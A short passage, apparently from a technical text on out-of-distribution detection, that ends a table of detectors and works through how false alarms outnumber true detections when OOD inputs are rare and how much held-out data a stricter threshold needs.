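| KL-Matching, 51 data sets | 1 image | A classifier and typical outputs for each class | 54% |
| EigenScore, house numbers | 1 image | A diffusion model, training statistics and tuned settings | About 37% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also too high when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, 100,000 inputs will include about 100 OOD ones. A detector that catches 96% of them will find 96 and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

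A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but setting one takes more data. To estimate the score that only one in-distribution input in 1,000 exceeds, an engineer needs several thousand in-distribution inputs that the detector was not trained on, because a sample of 1,000 would contain only one input above that score on average.
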